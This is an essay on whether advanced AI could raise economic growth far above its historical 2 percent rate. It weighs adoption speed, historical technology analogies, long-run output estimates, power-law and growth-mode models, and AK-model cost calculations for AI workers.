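AI seems to be spreading much faster than electric motors did, though the figures for the two measure different things. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power almost two decades after the first power stations. That share measures how much work the motors did, whereas a worker who asks a chatbot just one question a day counts as a daily user of AI.

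*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes a similar complaint about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a suitable model automatically. The update raised use without any change in users' habits, which has no parallel in the slow rebuilding of factories.

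Many people who expect AI to matter enormously agree that adoption is slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could have a much greater economic effect than it was having, even if the technology never improved again. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that he blamed the gap on slow adoption by companies, which face practical difficulties, uncertain regulation and their own inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing, according to *Lab vs. Life*, that each generation of AI can come only after people have widely deployed the one before. If that is right, slow adoption will also slow invention.

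Patel thinks sufficiently capable AI would avoid much of this delay. A skilled immigrant finds a job or starts a company without the government having to work out how to fit her into the economy, and he expects AI that can replace a person to do the same. This argument is good where the delay comes from people learning to use a tool, but weaker where it comes from regulation or from an owner who won't tear down a profitable factory. New firms run by AI might eventually drive that owner out of business, though.

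### Forecasts by analogy

In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used earlier technology waves to estimate how much AI could raise annual productivity growth over the next decade. Cunningham (2025) summarises their results in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year if it matched the electricity wave in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computing wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Their separate estimate, based on the tasks AI can do, has a median of 0.68 points.

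Their forecast based on electricity begins in 2024, though they also say that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. That start date makes sense only if AI was already near the end of a similar delay, or if it is spreading much faster than electricity did. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs explicitly allowed for a delay in their 2023 forecast. They expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, about the same as after the electric motor and the personal computer, but only once adoption is widespread. They say such booms begin about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

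An extra 1.3 points of growth a year for a decade would leave output about 14 percent higher, after which growth could return to its old rate. So even if AI is just like electricity or computing, the natural forecast is a temporary rise in growth. Growth would stay at 2 percent only if something else slowed by the same amount.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, extended the comparison to 2100. They added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, growth in world income per person in DICE declines to 1.8 percent a year by the end of the century. In their version, AI can raise TFP growth, but by less as technology advances and ideas get harder to find. It also lets machines do a larger share of production.

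When Ye and colleagues calibrated AI to resemble information technology, growth settled at about 2.1 percent a year, which doubles income in 33 years. When they calibrated it to the first three industrial revolutions, growth rose to 4.1 percent by 2100, which doubles income in 17 years. They chose the historical comparison for the faster case because direct evidence is scarce, so the 4.1 percent depends on an assumption about which past events AI resembles. The second and third industrial revolutions usually mean electricity and computing, so the faster case seems to draw partly on the same inventions that Karpathy cites as evidence of no change in the growth rate.

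### Whether AI belongs in the same class

All these comparisons assume that AI, like earlier technologies, will take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. Electric motors replaced shafts and belts, but people still ran the machines, sold the products and designed the next factory. Computers took over a lot of calculation and filing, and clerks moved to other work. Growth then depended on how productive people were at the tasks that remained.

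Transformative AI, by definition, can do most of the work people do. If it exists, people have far fewer tasks to move to, because AI can do much of that other work too. Patel told Karpathy that such AI would be "labor itself", as if the world had gained 10 billion people who could invent things and start companies. Steam engines and computers did not add to the supply of workers in this way.

Karpathy replied that computers were labour too. They did work that people used to do, and many jobs disappeared, but growth carried on as before. This is true, but it only shows what happens when machines take over a limited range of work. A computer in 1995 could do a company's payroll, but could not manage its staff or develop its next product. We can therefore learn little from the history of computing about a machine that can do all three.

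Karpathy was more convincing when he said that people wrongly imagine "God in a box". He expects AI to do some things well, fail at others and enter the economy gradually. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this partly denies the premise of artificial general intelligence. Mowshowitz is right, but Karpathy is entitled to predict that the AI people build will be less capable than that premise assumes. Karpathy guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work a person could do from home. If so, AI could do all of that work and still leave people most of the work in the economy. His 2 percent forecast would then be reasonable, but it would not be about transformative AI.

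Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, adds that the widespread automation Narayanan himself expects would be quite unlike the internet. Both are right that gradual effects are weak evidence about how large the effects will eventually be.

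Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI lie outside the technology, in regulation and organisations, so better AI would not remove them. Someone could therefore expect AI to match people at nearly everything and still expect its effects to take decades. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) overlooks this in *AI is not a normal technology*, which says the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, but better.

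Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is most capable and most widely used there. Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most code, but employment of software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved. He thinks most other cognitive work has the same structure.

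Mounk asked whether this only reflects how new the technology is. ChatGPT was about three and a half years old, and AI might learn to choose worthwhile problems and test its own work within another three, five or ten years. New companies could also be organised around AI from the start. The Business Standard column is sceptical about AI's wider effects, but notes that AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that had puzzled the world's best minds for years. Because AI's abilities are changing this quickly, the fact that software engineers still have jobs in 2026 is good evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about 2050.

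## Ten thousand years of rising growth rates

Growth of 2 percent a year cannot have gone on for long before 1870. Income per person in the United States was then about $3,000 a year, in 2009 dollars. If it had grown by 2 percent a year for the previous 300 years, it would have been about $8 a year in 1570 (3,000 divided by 1.02 to the power of 300), which is too little to survive on.

The economist Lant Pritchett made an argument of this kind in 1997. People need a minimum amount of food, so average income can never have been below some floor. Incomes in the 19th century were not far above that floor, which leaves little room for earlier growth. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) considers this argument close to definitive.

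The argument shows, without ancient statistics, that growth in income per person was close to zero for most of history. But it doesn't show whether growth rose gradually or suddenly, or how fast total output grew, since output can rise with population while income per person stays flat. For that, forecasters need estimates of how much the world produced thousands of years ago.

### The estimates and how good they are

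Davidson took his long-run figures from David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman multiplied estimates of world population and income per person to get world output back to 10,000 BCE and, much more tentatively, to a million years ago. His series gives these average growth rates.

| Period | Average growth of world output, per year |
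|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

In Davidson's summary of the series, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The last date looks too early, because on Roodman's figures growth averaged about 2 percent from 1870 to 1940 and did not pass 3 percent until the 1950s. Even with the later date, the second tenfold rise took only about 550 years, compared with about 6,400 for the first.

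Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation would put the next tenfold rise, from 3 to 30 percent, within a few decades. Taken literally, that forecast has already failed. If the time each rise took had kept shrinking by the same factor, the third would have taken about 50 years and ended around 2000. Anyone extrapolating the series needs a more careful method and needs to know how much of it was actually measured.

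The figures for most of the period rest on very little evidence. Roodman took his population figures up to 1400 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who could draw on a few ancient censuses and on how many people each kind of farming could feed. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from theirs by more than 30 percent where they overlap, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

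The income figures rest on even less evidence. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed an average income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars, Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also estimated world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his data falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, although historians think European survivors became richer.

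On these figures, average world income was only $884 in 1870, little more than double the subsistence level. At 2 percent growth, income would have risen from subsistence to that level in 40 years. World population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 603 million in 1700. So the record before the 18th century mostly tracks population and contains almost no information about how productive each person was.

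A database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on gives a rough idea of the errors. Its compilers put the uncertainty at 1 percent for the year 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Errors of this size can make an acceleration look like a slowdown. According to the table, growth fell from 0.13 percent a year in the last millennium BCE to 0.04 percent in the first millennium CE. But if world output in the year 1 was half of Roodman's estimate, and his other figures are right, growth rose from about 0.06 percent to about 0.11 percent.

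Growth has been much faster over the last two centuries than before, and no plausible error in the data could change that conclusion. The pattern of growth within the earlier period is uncertain, and most of the disagreement about the long-run record is about that pattern.

### Smooth acceleration

One reading is that growth has been speeding up all along, because a bigger human economy grows faster than a smaller one. In its simplest form, this is a power law:

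growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is zero and super-exponential if B is positive, in which case the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to population. They fitted it to estimates covering the previous 2,000 years, found that it matched them remarkably well, and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking, but they were serious about the fit. The equation failed within a decade of publication because people began having fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

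Roodman knew of this failure and thought it should make forecasters humble, but he also thought the equation deserved another try with economic output instead of population. Output seemed a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate, and its growth had not slowed nearly as much as population growth.

He added to the power law a constant rate of decay, to represent the loss of knowledge and capital, and randomness. In his model, luck affects growth at every moment, and the effects carry forward. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so one disaster can delay later growth. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to value options on shares.

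A model like this produces a range of possible histories. Roodman ran 20 simulations starting from the world of 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy took off before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not taken off by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 simulations, and actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. On a suitably stretched chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples along a straight line.

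Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible rather than nearly certain, but it made almost no difference. The median date for growth to pass 30 percent a year is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

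Roodman thinks infinite output is impossible, and that predicting it shows the model leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up, such as the time new inventions take to spread or the limits on natural resources. When he added natural resources to a related model and let economic activity deplete them, output shot upward and then collapsed to nearly zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries, and that it could expand enormously or collapse. If it expands, he thinks AI is the most likely cause.

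This conclusion is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, and easier to defend. An equation that breaks down at some unknown point before growth becomes infinite may break down before growth reaches 30 percent, or even 5 percent.

### Where the model goes wrong

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. To predict output in 1820, he used figures up to 1700. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier surprises. If the model were right, the chance of any given three results in a row all being that high would be about one in a thousand. Roodman accepts that 19th-century growth probably broke with the past, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the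 industrial revolution as a small fluctuation in a longer trend.

Since 1960 the model's errors have gone the other way. It predicts that growth should have kept rising, but world growth peaked in the 1960s and early 1970s and has been lower since. The slowdown has pushed back the model's forecasts. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median date for infinity was 2031. Adding the data up to 2019 delayed it by 16 years, to 2047.

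The method also works poorly on income per person. Roodman fitted the same model to average world income and to income in France, which he used to represent the frontier because its records go back so far. In both cases, the typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE reached infinity before 6600 BCE. Incomes were flat for so long, and then rose so fast, that a smooth curve could not fit them. Only total output shows the smooth acceleration, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2 percent record.

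When Roodman extended his series back from 10,000 BCE to a million years ago, early humans had a 98 percent chance, under the fitted model, of never achieving lasting growth. Roodman suggests that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model is missing a lot. The second explanation seems more likely.

Roodman found that the forecast hardly depends on the unreliable ancient data. When he lowered all his figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. Errors in the average level of the early estimates therefore probably matter little. But the tests are less reassuring on the disputed question of whether growth was rising or roughly flat during those millennia, because he moved all the early figures in the same direction.

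### Starting from today's growth rate

Davidson found a more damaging problem with the 2043 date. The model calculates growth only from the size of the economy, not from how fast it has recently grown. It therefore predicts that, leaving aside the pandemic, world output should have grown by about 7 percent in 2020. Actual growth had averaged about 3.5 percent a year over the previous two decades, and growth in income per person at the frontier was about 2 percent.

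The gap has a large effect on the forecast. The growth rate has to double about 1.8 times to rise from 2 percent, the ordinary frontier rate, to 7 percent, and another 1.8 times to reach 24 percent, which is close to explosive growth. Because the model starts at 7 percent, it skips half of these doublings. They are also the slower half, since each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The power law makes it easy to see how much time this saves. Without randomness or decay, the number of years it takes growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

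(1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B

With B at 0.55, the growth rate takes (1/0.07 − 1/0.30) / 0.55, or about 20 years, to rise from 7 to 30 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for lower starting rates, alongside the dates Davidson got from simulations with an adjusted version of Roodman's full model.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to reach 30 percent, by the formula | Davidson's median date |
|---|---|---|
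| 7%, as the model predicts | 20 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world growth | 46 | about 2075 |
| 2%, recent frontier growth per person | 85 | 2110 to 2140 |

The last row is a range because Davidson tried two adjustments. In one, he cut the model's growth rate to two-sevenths at every step, which gave 2110. In the other, he made future growth depend on present growth and on how much the growth rate has tended to change in the past. That gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

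Davidson does not claim that the adjusted versions are better models. If the last few decades were unusually slow, starting from today's rate overcorrects. Of the two starting rates, 3.5 percent seems fairer because the model describes world output, which has been growing at that rate. The case for 2 percent is that population growth and catch-up by poorer countries will not last, so world growth will drift down towards the rate of the frontier economies.

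Either way, a reasonable change to one starting number moves the predicted date of explosive growth from the 2040s to the 2070s or the next century. The long-run series therefore can't support a forecast that explosive growth is about 20 years away. Even the later dates assume that whatever caused growth to accelerate before 1900 still does so. The fall in birth rates that made von Foerster's forecast fail is a good reason to doubt that.

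### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by fairly quick transitions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that three modes, hunting, farming and industry, fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Output doubled roughly every 200,000 years or more in the hunting mode and about every 900 years in the farming mode. His fit implies that output doubles about every six years in the industrial mode.

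Growth modes that each have a steady rate can together produce what looks like gradual acceleration. Suppose farming produces 100 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years, and neither rate changes. Total output at first grows by only 0.12 percent a year, because industry is such a small part of it. After a century the two sectors are about the same size, and the total grows by 2.3 percent a year. After two centuries industry makes up nearly all output, and growth levels off just below 5 percent.

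Someone who saw only the first hundred years of this economy could easily fit a power law to it and predict that growth would become infinite. If growth comes in modes, however, the growth rate stops rising once the new mode has taken over and stays level until another appears. This fits the past century better than smooth acceleration does.

Hanson's equation extends a simple sum by allowing one growth mode to replace another or work alongside it. He found that farming replaced hunting but industry complemented farming, which made the transition to industry smoother than the transition to farming.

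He found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over, and that each grew at least a hundred times faster than the one before. World output has grown about 185-fold since 1700 on Roodman's figures, so if the pattern holds, the industrial mode may be fairly near its end. A new mode growing a hundred times faster than one with a six-year doubling time would double output about every three weeks. Hanson concluded that the evidence "weakly suggests" such a mode could appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

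"Weakly" is the right word, because the forecast rests on only two transitions and the date of the earlier one is uncertain by many centuries. Hanson's own numbers also changed a great deal in a short time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to an internet mailing list, he put the current doubling time at 15 years and expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. A four-year doubling time would be dramatic, but far slower than a doubling every few weeks.

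The six-year doubling is also a problem, because it amounts to growth of about 12 percent a year, and the world economy has never sustained anything close to that. The most recent doubling of output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. In Hanson's equation, the world is still approaching the full industrial rate, so the equation too implies that growth should have risen considerably since he wrote. A simpler version of his idea, in which the industrial mode settles at 3 or 4 percent, avoids this problem. But then the industrial mode is much less than a hundred times faster than farming, which leaves less of a pattern to extend.

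### A single step

The simplest reading is that income growth was close to zero until the industrial revolution, then rose once to its modern level. Benjamin Jones presents this as an alternative to smooth acceleration but does not choose between them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, is more doubtful about smooth acceleration. He thinks the early data are too poor to show growth rising steadily over thousands of years, and that one exceptional transition may account for most of the increase.

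Roodman's own figures for France fit this reading well, since on a chart covering a thousand years they look much like a step. French income per person rose from $1,469 in 1300 to $1,867 in 1820, in 2011 dollars, or about 0.05 percent a year. Growth then averaged 1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1.4 percent from 1870 to 1913.

Growth in world output kept rising from 1700 until the 1960s, which is harder to reconcile with a single step. But countries industrialised at different times. If ten equally large economies each jump from no growth to 2 percent, one every 15 years, world growth climbs gradually for more than a century even though each country's growth changes suddenly. Catch-up growth, like Japan's after the Second World War, makes the climb steeper.

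The idea of a single step fits the leading country's record less well. Philippon's figures show British growth picking up in the second half of the 17th century and again around 1830, and American growth after 1870 was faster than British growth had ever been. If this was one step, it took at least two centuries, so it may be better to call it a single transition from slow to fast growth.

Davidson argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, another tenfold rise to 30 percent has some precedent. Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the old growth rate, which nobody knows. If growth used to be 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning growth of 300 percent a year would be plausible. If it used to be zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference between the old and new rates is about 3 percentage points in all of these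 cases. On this view, the earlier rise of about 3 points is no precedent for a rise of 27.

He adds that growth of 30 percent a year would be unlike anything in the past. American income per person today is perhaps 100 times what people need to survive. Twenty-five years of 30 percent growth would multiply it by several hundred, so a single generation would have to raise income by a far larger factor than all earlier generations combined.

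Davidson replied with an imagined argument between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so it might rise tenfold again. The other answers that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent growth, which would double the economy every 25 years or so, is absurd. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting a past growth rate only if the economy kept it up for several doublings in a row, which rules out choosing a figure close to zero to get an enormous ratio.

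The story of 1600 is a good answer to anyone who rejects 30 percent growth merely because it sounds incredible. It is not much evidence that such growth will happen, because Davidson picked a date that he knew came before a huge acceleration. An economist who made the same argument in 1970, when world growth was near 5 percent, would have been wrong for at least the next half century. Davidson agreed that this objection made him less inclined to rely on the ratio.

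### What all three readings share

The estimates are too poor to decide between the three readings. Smooth acceleration has the simplest equation and matches total output over 12,000 years, but it fits badly on either side of 1900. Growth modes and a single transition match the modern period better, partly because they allow a break wherever one seems to improve the fit, but a theory that flexible can fit almost any history.

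However, growth rates have changed greatly at least once on any of these accounts. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, treats it as undisputed that the last 200 years or so have been much shorter than the hunting and farming periods before them and have had dramatically faster growth, whether the cause was continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. The conclusion would hold even if every ancient figure in Roodman's series were wrong, because extending 2 percent growth back to 1570 implies an average income of $8 a year, which is too little to live on.

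Economic growth has no natural rate of 2 percent. The 2 percent record starts just after the largest known change in the growth rate, so it can't show that the rate never changes. Interpretations of the longer history differ on whether to expect another change. If growth accelerates smoothly, its rate should already be rising. Hanson's pattern puts a new growth mode some time in the next century. If there was only a single transition, there is no reason to expect a second unless something brings back the conditions that caused the first.

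## The feedback between people and ideas, and whether AI could restore it

The loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people, could have made growth accelerate for thousands of years. If the loop broke in the late 19th century, growth would have stopped accelerating soon after the 2 percent record begins. The loop may therefore explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed it.

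Davidson built his case for explosive growth around this explanation, arguing that AI workers could restart the loop.

### Why ideas differ from machines

Feedback does not always make growth accelerate. A country with more machines produces more and can invest some of the extra output in still more machines. But if the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less than the last, and eventually nobody is free to operate the new ones.

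Many people can use the same idea at once. A farmer who lends his plough to a neighbour has to stop ploughing, but if the neighbour copies its design, both can plough. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason, and Paul Romer made the point central to growth theory in 1990.

Suppose a country copies every farm and workshop and finds enough people to staff the copies. The copies can use the existing designs, so output doubles. If the larger population also invents tools that make every farm and workshop 10 percent more productive, output rises to 2.2 times its original level. Output has then grown by more than the inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

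For growth to keep accelerating, extra output also has to increase the inputs to production. An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in them. People were accumulable too when more food meant more surviving children, and so were ideas, because more people produced more ideas. Land was not accumulable, so the feedback was weaker when production depended more on land.

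### Kremer's evidence

The economist Michael Kremer tested this account in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and each person is equally likely to invent something. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population since one million BC and found that it held over most of history. But those estimates have the same weaknesses as Roodman's, and von Foerster had already fitted a similar curve without the theory.

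Kremer's other test compared five populations that, unlike modern countries, could not use one another's ideas: those of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island nearby. Rising seas had separated them about 10,000 years ago, when they were all hunter-gatherers. By 1500 their technology differed greatly, and their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population.

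Two unrelated rankings of five regions would match exactly once in 120 times. But the larger regions had other advantages. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might on its own explain why farming began in one and not the other. With only five cases, we cannot separate the effect of population from the effect of land and wildlife.

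Most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution. Davidson thinks the feedback loop between people and ideas probably mattered a great deal but was not the only cause. That seems fair, since the evidence suggests the loop contributed to the acceleration but doesn't show how much.

### How the loop broke

From about 1880, birth rates in the richest countries fell even though incomes were rising, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number.

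Two theories of long-run growth include this change. In a 2001 model by Charles Jones, people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, they do so once technology advances quickly enough. In both models, growth accelerates before the change and is steady after it.

World population kept growing long after 1880, and the number of researchers grew faster still. That could sustain growth, but growth was no longer producing the extra people. Semi-endogenous growth theory, the account in which ideas get harder to find, describes what happens next with one equation:

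growth rate of productivity = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of productivity, R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as productivity rises.

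Productivity can grow at a steady rate only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This happens when

growth of productivity = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing by 6 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. The formula assumes that λ and β stay constant and that research effort has been growing at the same rate for a long time. If effort stopped growing in this example, productivity growth would halve in about 17 years and keep falling towards zero.

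Losing one accumulable input could end the acceleration. Suppose countries spend a fixed share of output on research. A 1 percent rise in output then raises research effort by 1 percent, which eventually raises productivity by λ/β percent. This ratio is about 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy. The extra output also pays for 1 percent more of every accumulable input, which raises output by d percent, where d is the combined weight of those inputs in production. If 0.32 + d is greater than 1, each round of the loop adds more than the one before, and growth accelerates. Losing an input lowers d, which could bring the sum below 1.

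Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive this condition more rigorously. The weights in the next table are rounded illustrations.

| Economy | Accumulable inputs | d | 0.32 + d | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, with land given a weight of a quarter | People and tools | 0.75 | 1.07 | Accelerates |
| Rich countries since about 1880 | Machines and buildings | 0.33 | 0.65 | Does not accelerate |
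| AI does all work | AI systems, robots, machines and buildings | 1.00 | 1.32 | Accelerates |

The first row is the least certain. It applies a modern estimate of research returns to ancient farmers, and if land's weight were above 0.32, the total would fall below 1 and growth would not have accelerated. The second row's total is far enough below 1 that small errors would not change the result.

Davidson used several growth models to compare two explanations for why growth stopped accelerating: births fell, or ideas became harder to find in the 20th century. When population kept rising with output, growth in the models accelerated even with research returns as poor as those of the 20th century. Growth stopped accelerating without that population response, even when research returns were much better. This supports the demographic explanation, but only within models that already assume ideas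 drive growth.

### Replacing workers with machines

Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can, for less money. Companies could then increase the supply of labour by building more robots. This scenario matches the third row of the table, where every important input can once again be accumulated.

Even without new ideas, growth would depend on different things. In the standard model, output is

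Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital, L is labour, and α (alpha) is the weight of capital, usually about a third. If machines replace labour completely, L drops out and α becomes 1:

Y = A × K

Economists call this the AK model. A now means the output each dollar of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, capital and output both grow at a rate of s × A before subtracting depreciation, the wear and ageing of machines.

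Suppose s is 0.25 and A is 0.4. Machines worth $100 then produce $40 of output a year, and investors put $10 of it into new machines, so the economy grows by 10 percent. If A doubles to 0.8, the same machines produce $80, investment rises to $20, and growth doubles to 20 percent. With depreciation of 5 percent a year, the two rates would be 5 and 15 percent.

In today's economy, a one-time doubling of productivity would raise growth only for a while, because there would again be too few workers for the new machines. In the AK model, the same doubling raises growth permanently, and if AI researchers keep improving productivity (the A in the model), the growth rate keeps rising.

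These results depend on strong assumptions. Machines must do every task, including making more machines, and their price must not rise as demand for them grows. Land, energy and materials must not run short, and people must keep investing a quarter of their income. The argument for explosive growth rests on how closely, and for how long, these conditions would hold.

### What an AI worker would cost

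An AI system that can do every job will not increase growth much if each copy is very expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu, of the AI forecasting organisation Epoch AI, worked out how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to reach 30 percent a year. They assumed that technology stands still, that each AI worker is as productive as the average American, and that labour has a weight of 0.7 and other capital 0.3. If people save 20 percent of output, an AI worker would have to cost about $15,000.

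To estimate the actual cost, they took the price of computing in 2023 and assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. The result was also about $15,000, so their central estimate only just produces explosive growth.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, making AI workers ten times more expensive cuts growth by a factor of five. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which they treat as a high estimate, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would grow by about 6 percent a year. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. But they cite an estimate that computing prices halve every two and a half years, which would reduce the cost of the same worker to one-sixteenth after a decade.

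The cost of robots is a bigger gap in the calculation, because the $15,000 covers only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would give growth of about 7 percent. They expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, but don't say how much cheaper.

They also leave out depreciation at first. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year, which is plausible for computer chips, people would have to save 40 percent of output instead of 20. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but it is about twice what Western countries usually save.

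This calculation shows that growth could rise well above 2 percent even if AI workers never had a new idea, provided they could do all the work and did not cost too much. It does not show that growth would reach 30 percent.

### How likely the two reports think it is

In the body of his report, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than one in three. In an appendix, he put his overall estimate at about 30 percent.

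Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They also give about even odds of explosive growth if AI can do nearly all work. These estimates are consistent only if they think such AI is very likely to arrive this century. But by "about as likely as not" they mean anything from 33 to 66 percent, so the first estimate could be lower than the second, and the AI's arrival less likely than that.

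They reached this judgement after considering nine objections. They gave five of them, including regulation and slow automation, each a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, and the other four each a 1 to 10 percent chance. Suppose the figures are 20 percent for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be about 27 percent.

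Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems in general, they will probably get around several bottlenecks, and if they are not, several bottlenecks will remain at once. The argument is reasonable, but it means the even odds depend heavily on a guess about how closely the objections are linked.

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu draw on this history to argue that regulation could delay AI's effects but would struggle to prevent them for several decades. The British case is only a partial guide, because Britain was eager to use the machines it kept from foreigners, while a government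 that feared AI might restrict it at home.

### Whether the result depends on exact numbers

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks these models assume their conclusion. In the foundation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he points out that the AK model is extremely sensitive to α. If α is slightly below 1, each extra machine adds a little less than the last and growth eventually fades. If α is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity, so Hammond considers explosive growth a trivial result of choosing the right value.

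He is right about the very long run, but if α is only slightly below 1, growth slows little over the range that matters. Suppose α is 0.95 and the capital stock is growing by 20 percent a year. By the time capital has grown a hundredfold, its growth rate has fallen only to 16 percent. With α at 0.7, it would have fallen to 5 percent.

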